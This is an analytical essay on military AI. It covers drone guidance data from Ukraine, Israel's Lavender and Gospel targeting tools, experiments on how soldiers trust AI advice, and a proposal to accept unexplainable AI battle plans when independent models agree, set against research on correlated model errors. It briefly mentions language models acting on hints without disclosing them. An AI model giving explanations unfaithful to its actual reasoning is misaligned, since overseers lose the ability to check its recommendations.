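A hit rate can be perfectly accurate and still mislead a unit that faces different targets. Michael's experience suggests how this could happen. He found that the target had to stand out clearly from its background and that summer conditions made this harder, but he thought the guidance would be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Suppose guided drones and skilled manual pilots hit these two kinds of targets at the following rates (the numbers are invented):

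| Target | Guided drone | Skilled pilot | Share of targets in the road sector | Share of targets in the forest sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on open roads | 85% | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Guns and infantry under trees | 35% | 50% | 10% | 80% |

In the road sector, the guided drone hits 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80 percent of its targets, compared with 59 percent for the pilots. The brigade there correctly reports that the guidance is much better. A commander in the forest sector reads the report and orders the same drone, but there it hits only 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 35 = 45 percent, while the pilots would have hit 52 percent. Neither the drone's software nor its performance against either kind of target has changed.

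The solution is to keep a separate record for each kind of target, which would have let the forest commander do this calculation before ordering anything. This works only if the categories reflect the differences that affect the network's performance. A gun under bare branches in February and the same gun under leaves in July may need separate entries, and each added category leaves fewer flights for estimating each rate.

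### The case for learning in combat

Ukrainian engineers could fairly answer that no test range would have tested their drones better than combat has. In a trial observed by The New York Times, NORDA's software followed a car around fields for half an hour without losing it, but the car was slow and alone, it was daylight, and there were no branches or power lines in the way. At the front, drones face real weather, jamming and camouflage.

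Combat also gives developers and units quick feedback. Bumblebee's developers logged flight data, corrected the software and released updates that units could download remotely. One early attack hit the entrance to a cellar. By January 2025 a Bumblebee had stopped a moving truck, and the attack on the armored vehicle came three months later. Units can learn this way because a failed flight usually means only a lost drone and a missed target. Jajcay puts the cost of an ordinary FPV sortie at about $500. After 100 missions, a unit also has a record of how the drone performs in its own sector against the targets it faces.

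This argument is convincing on whether a drone will hit the target its pilot has chosen. A unit's complete log from the past month, including failures, is better evidence than a perfect score on a test range or a pamphlet about someone else's flights.

Combat is much worse at showing whether a drone hit the right target. Another drone filmed the strike on the warehouse, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers. On a test range, testers know which tank is inflatable and which van is carrying civilians. By the rule for clean trials, showing that a drone picks a civilian vehicle less than once in 1,000 strikes would take about 3,000 strikes without such an error, and someone would have to establish what the drone had hit each time.

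This gap will matter more as the software takes over the choice of target. Ukraine's defense ministry says AI on its long-range drones now identifies military equipment in live video during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. In most of the flights recorded so far, a person picked the target and the network followed it, so even 100,000 more flights of that kind would provide very little evidence of how well a network chooses targets.

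## Israeli targeting software and experiments on military judgement

Ukrainian pilots mostly still choose their own targets, whereas the Israeli military used software to help choose targets in Gaza. Its best-known programs are Gospel, which suggests places to strike, and Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Critics say officers approved the suggestions almost automatically, which would be automation bias on a very large scale. But experiments on soldiers and cadets have mostly found them reluctant to follow a machine.

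### How the software filled the target list

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the new software produced 100 a day. On November 2, 2023, the military said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

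Lavender raised a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for appearing in Hamas files, and for often changing address and phone number. Frequent changes of address and phone number are a much weaker clue in wartime, because families fleeing bombing make them too. Unless engineers corrected for this, the software would have given higher scores to displaced people with no ties to Hamas.

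The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender in April 2024, and Fortune (2024) and many other outlets covered their account. Their sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name. One officer said that even a reviewer who wasn't sure about a name knew that "statistically it's fine" (quoted in Informed Comment, 2024).

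The 10 percent error rate must be the share of people on the list who were not militants, which would be 3,700 people. If the software had wrongly marked 10 percent of everyone who was not a militant, the list would have included about 200,000 people in a territory of some two million, and it was much shorter than that. A former British officer told The National that Israeli target officers accepted a probability of 80 percent (*Data-driven deaths*, 2025). That is compatible with a 10 percent error rate, because a list of everyone scoring 80 percent or more can easily average 90.

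Neither figure helps a reviewer decide about a particular name. If 90 percent of the names on the list are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without checking is right 90 percent of the time, so human review is useful only if it catches some of the incorrect 10 percent.

### Seconds, minutes or hours

In April 2024 the Israeli military told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that its software only helped analysts organize intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with what the three people told Dwoskin about Lavender's scores. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that even a tool that only finds correlations would reasonably count as a decision-support system. The military also told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official said that an officer had to approve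 every recommendation.

The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary produced by The Guardian. It draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* gives the military's side, which is that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions and that the air force has sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

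Later reporting casts doubt on the claim that approvals took 20 seconds. Dwoskin found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommended target. Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation in a footnote and conclude that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel still describes approvals that took seconds. The accounts may describe different units or different steps, since vetting a name and approving a strike are separate jobs.

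The footnote makes the investigation sound more reassuring than it is. At the start of the war, the military cut the human-derived evidence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any such evidence. One source said reviewers at times had to confirm only that the target was male. That check would remove about half the mistakes from a random list of names, but almost none from a list that was already nearly all men. More time would not have helped a reviewer who had no independent evidence to examine.

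The reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. Commanders therefore could not weigh a finding by its source, which mattered because an internal audit had found one of the language programs less accurate than a human officer.

One of the tools Dwoskin describes was transparent. Analysts estimated how many civilians remained near about 50 buildings by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and dividing by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and the tower detects 200 phones. The formula gives 20 percent, which is green. If there are two and a half people for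 every working phone, because children have none and batteries run out, 500 people are still there. They might also all be sheltering in the building on the list. A soldier in the unit saw these flaws because the formula was so simple. The soldier was stunned by it, but the unit had orders to use it.

### A replica tested on 2,015 military personnel

Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting system's interface and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They published the results in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says they set out to learn whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer a human analyst's judgment.

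*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

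Shereshevsky does not give the size of the gap, but a rough calculation suggests it could have been as small as 6 percentage points. A difference of about that size would have been statistically significant if each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources, and each participant judged one strike. The real gap could also have been several times larger. By the same calculation, the gap may not have fully disappeared, since a remaining difference of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone undetected. The paper's abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, states only that explainable features reduced the aversion.

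The "explainable" version seems to have shown evidence about the target rather than how the software worked. A reader commenting on Schneier's post says the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data, which is roughly what a commander would get from a human analyst. An officer who reads that a man was in contact with a known militant can weigh that fact, and perhaps check it, without knowing how an algorithm used it.

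Such a display can be accurate without being a faithful explanation. Suppose a man's score is high mainly because he has changed phones four times, but the screen shows a WhatsApp group he belongs to. The officer has learned something true about him, but not why the software marked him. Another of Schneier's readers objected that an officer can't tell what a display leaves out. Three points in favor of a strike may look convincing when a fourth, not shown, would have ruled it out.

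### Willingness to approve is not calibrated trust

An approval rate does not show whether people trusted the software when it was right. To find that out, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count those separately. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and an army tries two new displays (the numbers are invented):

| Display | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Total approved |
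|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| Display that exposes errors | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 70 |
| Display that only reassures | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |

Both displays raise approvals from 60 to 70, so comparing total approvals would not distinguish them. The display that exposes errors prevents ten wrong strikes, while the one that only reassures users leads to two more.

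According to the abstract, the explainable features did lead to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, which is encouraging. But thoughtful officers can still be wrong, and factors unrelated to the recommendation also influenced them. According to the same reader's summary, officers who felt vengeful toward the enemy, were politically conservative or were male tended to approve more recommendations.

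The reluctance may also not be algorithm aversion, because the software may not have been as good as the analysts. An officer who suspects that the software is slightly less reliable would behave as Shereshevsky describes. Suppose the officer rates the military value of hitting a real militant at 10, believes the analyst is right 90 percent of the time and the software 80 percent, and approves a strike if its expected value exceeds the expected civilian harm. The analyst's target is then worth 9 and the software's 8. The officer would approve both strikes if the expected harm were 3, but only the analyst's if it were 8.5. A modest difference in confidence can therefore decide some high-harm strikes without affecting low-harm ones. The legal test is less mechanical, but it also compares expected harm with expected advantage.

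Explanations may also do less for trust once a system has visibly failed, as the US Army found with its small infantry robot.

### West Point cadets who could change their answer

The West Point experiment comes closer to measuring calibration, because the researchers knew the right answers. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden picture. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

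The cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues give two sets of switching rates that show this, but don't reconcile them. Their summary tables list 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, while their main comparison lists 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Cadets switched almost as often on a person's advice (6.1 percent) as on an AI's (6.5 percent). They switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), a difference that hardly affected the public.

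Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets behaved sensibly. But the experiment randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were relying on a claim about testing that they could not check, much like an officer who reads the same claim in a contractor's brochure.

On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The total number of rounds used to calculate those percentages includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

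Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which they call algorithm aversion. These rates are probably much too high. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and their 516 cadet rounds are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right when the AI agreed with them and so had nothing to change.

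The practice rounds, in which the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, allow a rough correction. The AI should have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258. At their practice rate, the cadets would have started with the right answer in 199 of those rounds and the wrong one in 59. They switched in 29, so they rejected a good correction in the other 30 of the 59, or about half the time. The public was right in only 52 percent of practice rounds, and the same method suggests that it rejected about four good corrections in five. These estimates are loose because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets were better than the public at taking good advice as well as at refusing bad advice.

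It is hard to say how much of this came from military training, because the cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and were much better at the task before receiving any advice. They were also volunteers, a little under half of those the course director emailed, and received a small amount of course credit.

### A gunner who ignores the labels

Australian researchers put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting soldiers from a distance (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of commercial object-recognition software, and some of the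 labels were wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether right or wrong, but the object the stranger was carrying had a large one. If the researchers' model has the usual logistic form, its coefficients imply that in the clearer version of one series, cadets correctly shot about 93 percent of strangers carrying a rifle and wrongly shot about 71 percent of those carrying a camera.

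Correct labels could have prevented some of those shots, so ignoring them could do harm. But with 81 participants, the experiment can't rule out that a correct label raised or lowered that 29 percent by 8 or 9 points. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them all. The researchers suggest that people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool.

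### How the field and the laboratory could both be right

An Israeli analyst looking at a Lavender score has no picture that would settle whether a man is a militant, whereas cadets in both the American and Australian studies could look at the aircraft or the stranger for themselves. The rounds most like the analyst's job are those with the harder pictures, which Kahn and colleagues left out of their analysis of errors because participants could not verify the answers.

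The analysts also worked under pressure that no experiment reproduced. About 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock in the first days of the war. RUSI says the hurried checks probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. An exhausted analyst with a quota may approve a name without believing the software. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization rather than with a bias in the operator.

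The participants in the replica study became most reluctant when they had to weigh heavy civilian harm themselves. Israeli officers in Gaza had less to decide, because their commanders had already set how many civilian deaths to accept. According to soldiers' testimony collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, the military had raised that number to about 15 for one low-level Hamas member.

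Repetition may also affect judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Participants in an experiment judge a handful of cases, while an analyst might see hundreds of plausible names and rarely learn which were wrong. An army could measure the effect by secretly adding files on known civilians to an ordinary shift, with no strike to follow, and checking whether analysts catch fewer of them as the hours pass or the quota rises.

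Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same decision because they involve different comparisons. Suppose officers approve 70 percent of wrong recommendations from human analysts and 55 percent of wrong recommendations from software. An experiment comparing the two sources would find aversion, because the officers are more skeptical of the software. But they still rely on the software far too much, since they approve more than half of its wrong recommendations. The replica study found no automation bias in the sense that participants did not favor the machine over people, but they could still have missed the machine's errors.

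Reluctance also does little to limit strikes when software produces so many more targets. By Kohavi's figures, the number of targets produced rose from 50 a year to 36,500. If officers had approved every target from the old process and rejected half of those from the new one, they would still have approved 365 times as many targets a year as before.

Shereshevsky considers this increase a more profound risk than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find enough targets. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have suggested presuming a software-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets.

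Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies would destroy much less without the software. Ben Daniel argues that AI made the scale of killing in Gaza possible, but an episode in the same article suggests otherwise. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. According to an Israeli newspaper, Netanyahu replied, "I don’t care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings.

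## A proposal to trust battle plans that no one can explain

An analyst with enough time and evidence can check a single name on a target list, but a plan for a whole campaign is harder to check because it combines many judgments about terrain, timing and the enemy. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect that commanders will get such plans from AI and that the best ones will look like mistakes. Andrew Hill holds a chair in management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command. They propose that a commander should follow a plan nobody can explain if several independently built AIs agree on it.

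### Why the best plans might look wrong

In 1863 the Union general Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind, marched deep into enemy territory and attacked the city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman, a very able general, expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair think AI will put commanders in Sherman's position. Software trained on huge numbers of simulated battles may find strategies that people would miss. The more original a strategy is, the less it resembles anything a commander has learned, and the harder it is to see why it should work.

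Hill and Blair don't think asking the AI for its reasons would help, because it might give a plausible story that has little to do with how it produced the plan. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. The experiments in which language models followed a hint without mentioning it support their concern.

Vicksburg is a poor example of an unexplainable plan, though. Sherman understood what Grant intended but thought it was too risky, and Grant could have argued the point with him. Hill and Blair write that Sherman went along because he knew and trusted his superior, so his trust came from familiarity. Grant might never have left his supply depots if he had needed a second general to arrive at the same plan independently.

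### Two checks borrowed from artillery

Before artillery fires, separate people calculate the settings for the guns, and the mission goes ahead only if their results match within a tolerance. Hill and Blair's "calibration by consensus" applies the same idea to AIs. Several AIs, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, work on the same problem, and people trust the answer if the AIs converge on it.

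"Calibration by disagreement" is modeled on how gunners adjust their aim. Gunners expect the first round to miss, see where it lands, and correct the next one. When AIs disagree, Hill and Blair treat the disagreement as a possible sign of bias, bad data or erratic behavior, and people investigate the cause.

Both checks run at machine speed, so people spend their time only on the conflicts. Without the checks, Hill and Blair expect human supervisors to either approve everything or slow the AI down to their own pace. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and lost time questioning the system's logic.

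The comparison with adjusting fire is weaker than the one with matching calculations. Gunners correct their aim by looking at where the shell landed, but when two AIs disagree, each one's output can be checked only against the other's, because nobody has tried either plan yet.

### How often two systems are wrong together

The value of agreement depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two systems are both wrong:

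p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally accurate systems fail on exactly the same problems. If each system is wrong 10 percent of the time, the formula gives 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent, or 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5.

The table works this out for two systems that choose between two answers, so that they always agree when both are wrong:

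| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Systems disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Correlated systems disagree less often, so they can look better than independent ones. An army that tracked only agreement would see it rise from 82 to 91 percent as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.5. It might take this as good news, although an agreed answer would be five times as likely to be wrong.

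Correlation is most damaging for the strange-looking plans that Hill and Blair care about. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 plans, 900 good and 100 bad. The commander's staff think 20 of the good plans and 50 of the bad ones look like blunders. A plan that looks like a blunder therefore has a 29 percent chance of being good (20 in 70).

A second AI, also wrong 10 percent of the time, then judges those 70 plans. If its errors are independent of the first AI's, it approves about 18 of the good plans and 5 of the bad ones, so 78 percent of the strange-looking plans that both AIs support are good. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it approves 19 of the good plans and about 27 of the bad ones, so only 41 percent are good.

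### Programs written apart that failed together

Engineers compared the outputs of independent programs long before modern AI. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On some Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe fallback when the programs disagreed, but a commander under attack may not have one, because waiting can also lose the battle.

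Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

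The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a researcher's blog post. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

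Knight and Leveson thought that students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were difficult, not because of the specification. More than one student, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. They also said that voting still had some use, but was less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts.

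Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times.

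This improvement is real, but it looks somewhat larger than it should because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average would have been about 173. Voting easily removes mistakes peculiar to one program, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle passing through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

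*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs' errors had been independent.

### Language models that share mistakes

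*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that an army could get independent AI planners just by buying them from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

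Better models can still make the check safer, because they also make fewer errors. If each system's error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the two systems will be wrong together 3.6 percent of the time instead of 5.5 percent.

Adding more models helps little. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors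 had been independent.

Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. But the panel was also worth about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

The best evidence for Hill and Blair's proposal comes from problems with definite answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers never unanimously gave a wrong answer on 530 math problems, but they did on 6 of 198 hard science questions. The paper counts four of the six as genuine errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the question asked for it per gram. Military planners also have many conventions, and AIs trained on the same field manuals may share them.

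The format of a question also affects how often models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same science questions with and without answers to choose from. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same 12.7 percent of the questions, a higher share than in the multiple-choice version. A battle plan is closer to a written answer. Hill and Blair's checks would still catch some of these failures, because models that are all wrong may give different answers.

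### Whether a plan has a right answer

A firing solution has one correct value, within a small tolerance, so if two crews get very different results, at least one has made a mistake. But two good battle plans can have almost nothing in common. Suppose ten plans would work equally well, and each of two AIs picks one at random. They will match only one time in ten, and the other nine times the check will hold back a good plan. People would have to step in constantly, and the army would lose the speed it wanted from the AI.

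When the AIs agree, they may have converged on the most conventional plan, which an enemy with a similar AI could predict. The method is meant to let brilliant, unorthodox plans through. But if only one AI proposes the equivalent of Grant's march on Vicksburg, the disagreement sends the plan to a human, who by Hill and Blair's own account may be unable to judge it.

It is also hard to tell when two plans match. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 language models often reached the same core ideas on open-ended questions, in different words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that the original paper's method counted too many answers as similar. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still passed its similarity threshold, because they responded to the same prompt. A program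 that compares battle plans by their wording could make the same mistake and treat an attack before the bridge is secure as equivalent to an attack after it is secure.

Hill and Blair could avoid much of this by having one AI propose a plan and asking the others only whether it will work, which is a question with an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. The others would then be forecasting, and Spiro (2026) found in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that AI forecasters also make correlated errors. Spiro gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about whether various events would happen. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

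Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because all the forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also older than today's. But a shared tendency to expect "yes" would be dangerous in a panel asked whether an attack will succeed.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the outcome. An army could ask each AI whether an attack will succeed and, in a separate question, whether it will fail. An AI that answers yes to both must be wrong once. If two AIs both do this for the same 6 plans out of 100, they share at least 6 errors. The test can't detect the error if both AIs say that a doomed attack will succeed and won't fail.

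*IFPV* (2026) describes another possibility, software that generates operational plans and then tests them against simulated adversaries. This comes closer to seeing how a plan works in battle, but only to the extent that the simulated enemy behaves like the real one. The paper acknowledges that the weaknesses of language models affect both the planning and the checking.

### From Go to war

Hill and Blair's main evidence that AI can be both brilliant and hard to understand comes from games, especially the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the move came to be seen as decisive.

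In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it in military planning too. An AI might recommend sending a tank into a town, where tanks are normally vulnerable to infantry, because it calculates that the enemy has no infantry there and that the tank can reach a vital bridge in time.

But unlike war, Go has fixed rules, and every game has a clear result. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, played itself 4.9 million times, and each game showed whether its strange moves worked. An army can run many simulated wars, but as Simpson points out, it doesn't fight its real enemy in training, and a real enemy adapts. Go players also see the whole board. Simpson notes that AI has beaten professional teams at Dota 2, a video game with hidden information and many players, so imperfect information alone isn't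 a barrier. Still, the makers of a video game decide what can happen in it.

AlphaGo also had a very simple goal, which was to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Simpson observes that it would prefer a 90 percent chance of a narrow win to an 89 percent chance of a big one. In war, a planner with the same kind of goal could choose a plan with a 90 percent chance of taking a town and 2,000 dead over one with an 89 percent chance and 200 dead. Several AIs with that goal would agree on the choice, so their agreement would not reveal that the goal was wrong.

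*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) goes further and argues that commanders have to infer the best explanation of new and incomplete evidence, which machine learning can't do, however much data it has, because it generalizes from past cases. This claim is too strong for current AI. Language models regularly suggest explanations for things they haven't seen before, such as a fault in a new program.

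Recent trials also suggest that AI can plan well, at least on a small scale. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in an experiment called DASH 3, 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that at least one of the AI tools, but not necessarily all of them, made fewer errors than people. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the previous experiment, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, but some would not have worked.

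These results support using AI for planning more than trusting plans that nobody understands. The evaluators could tell which plans were viable, so most of the plans probably weren't alien. "Viable" also means only that a force could carry out the plan, not that the plan would beat the enemy.

Simpson thinks that if an army knows an AI's plans will achieve its objectives better and at less risk to its soldiers, commanders have a duty to follow them. A patient may refuse a treatment whose basis the doctor can't explain, and bears the consequences. Soldiers can't refuse a plan in this way, so a commander shouldn't put them in more danger by choosing a different plan just because it can be explained. This argument depends on the army knowing that the AI's plans are better. By the rule for trials without a failure, it would take about 30 operations, all successful, to show that fewer than 10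 percent of the AI's plans fail, and another 30 using only its strange plans to show the same for those.

### The case for understanding what armies buy

Six weeks before Hill and Blair's article appeared, the same website published *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025). Roy Lindelauf is a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy and leads the Dutch defense ministry's data science center, and Herwin Meerveld is a serving air force officer. They argue that armed forces are buying AI on the strength of impressive presentations and need their own experts who understand how the systems work and where they fail.

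They give an example from their research on mission planning. One common method tests a few options and uses the results to estimate how others would perform. It usually assumes that small changes in a plan lead to small changes in the result, which is often false in war. If a bridge carried a 40-ton vehicle and then a 50-ton one safely, the method might rate a 60-ton tank as only slightly riskier, although the bridge will collapse under it. A planner who knows about the assumption can check the bridge, but two AIs that both make it will agree to send the tank.

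This is Lindelauf and Meerveld's best answer to Hill and Blair, although they were not writing in reply. An army can't judge whether two AIs are independent without knowing what data and methods went into them, and companies often keep that secret. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that keep a product closed to the general market but open to inspection by trusted government partners. An army could also give both AIs problems with known answers and measure how often they fail on the same ones, but this test covers only the kinds of problems the army thought to include.

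Knowing how a system works internally also has practical value. In the DASH 2 experiment, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Someone had to find the flaw in that algorithm, and a vote among systems with the same flaw would not have revealed it.

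Hill and Blair can reply that knowing how a system works in general doesn't explain a particular plan. Lindelauf and Meerveld partly concede this, writing that even for recognizing objects in pictures, explainability depends heavily on the model and its training data and often gets worse in new conditions. Hill and Blair would add that an army that waits for full understanding may lose to one that doesn't. Lindelauf and Meerveld answer that "fear clouds judgment" and that systems bought in a hurry fail in the field. Neither article has evidence from an actual war about which risk is greater.

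### What a commander would want to know

Officers have more immediate reasons to reject an unexplained plan. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that one soldier expected to "get punched in the face" after telling a commander that the computer had recommended a plan. Hawkins himself worries that nobody can check what the AI assumed or whether it understood the mission's goals. For example, an AI told to hold a town might produce a plan that involves flattening it.

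Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reports what three American generals said about the problem at a 2019 conference. Robert Brown, who had just retired from command of the Army in the Pacific, thought analysis might account for 75 percent of a decision when the data were good, and much less when they weren't. Richard Coffman wanted the machine to attach a confidence figure to everything it reported. He would accept a machine that did as well as a person, and noted that soldiers scanning through a gunsight find only 80 to 85 percent of what is there. David Kumashiro wanted someone to look at the output and ask, "does this make sense?"

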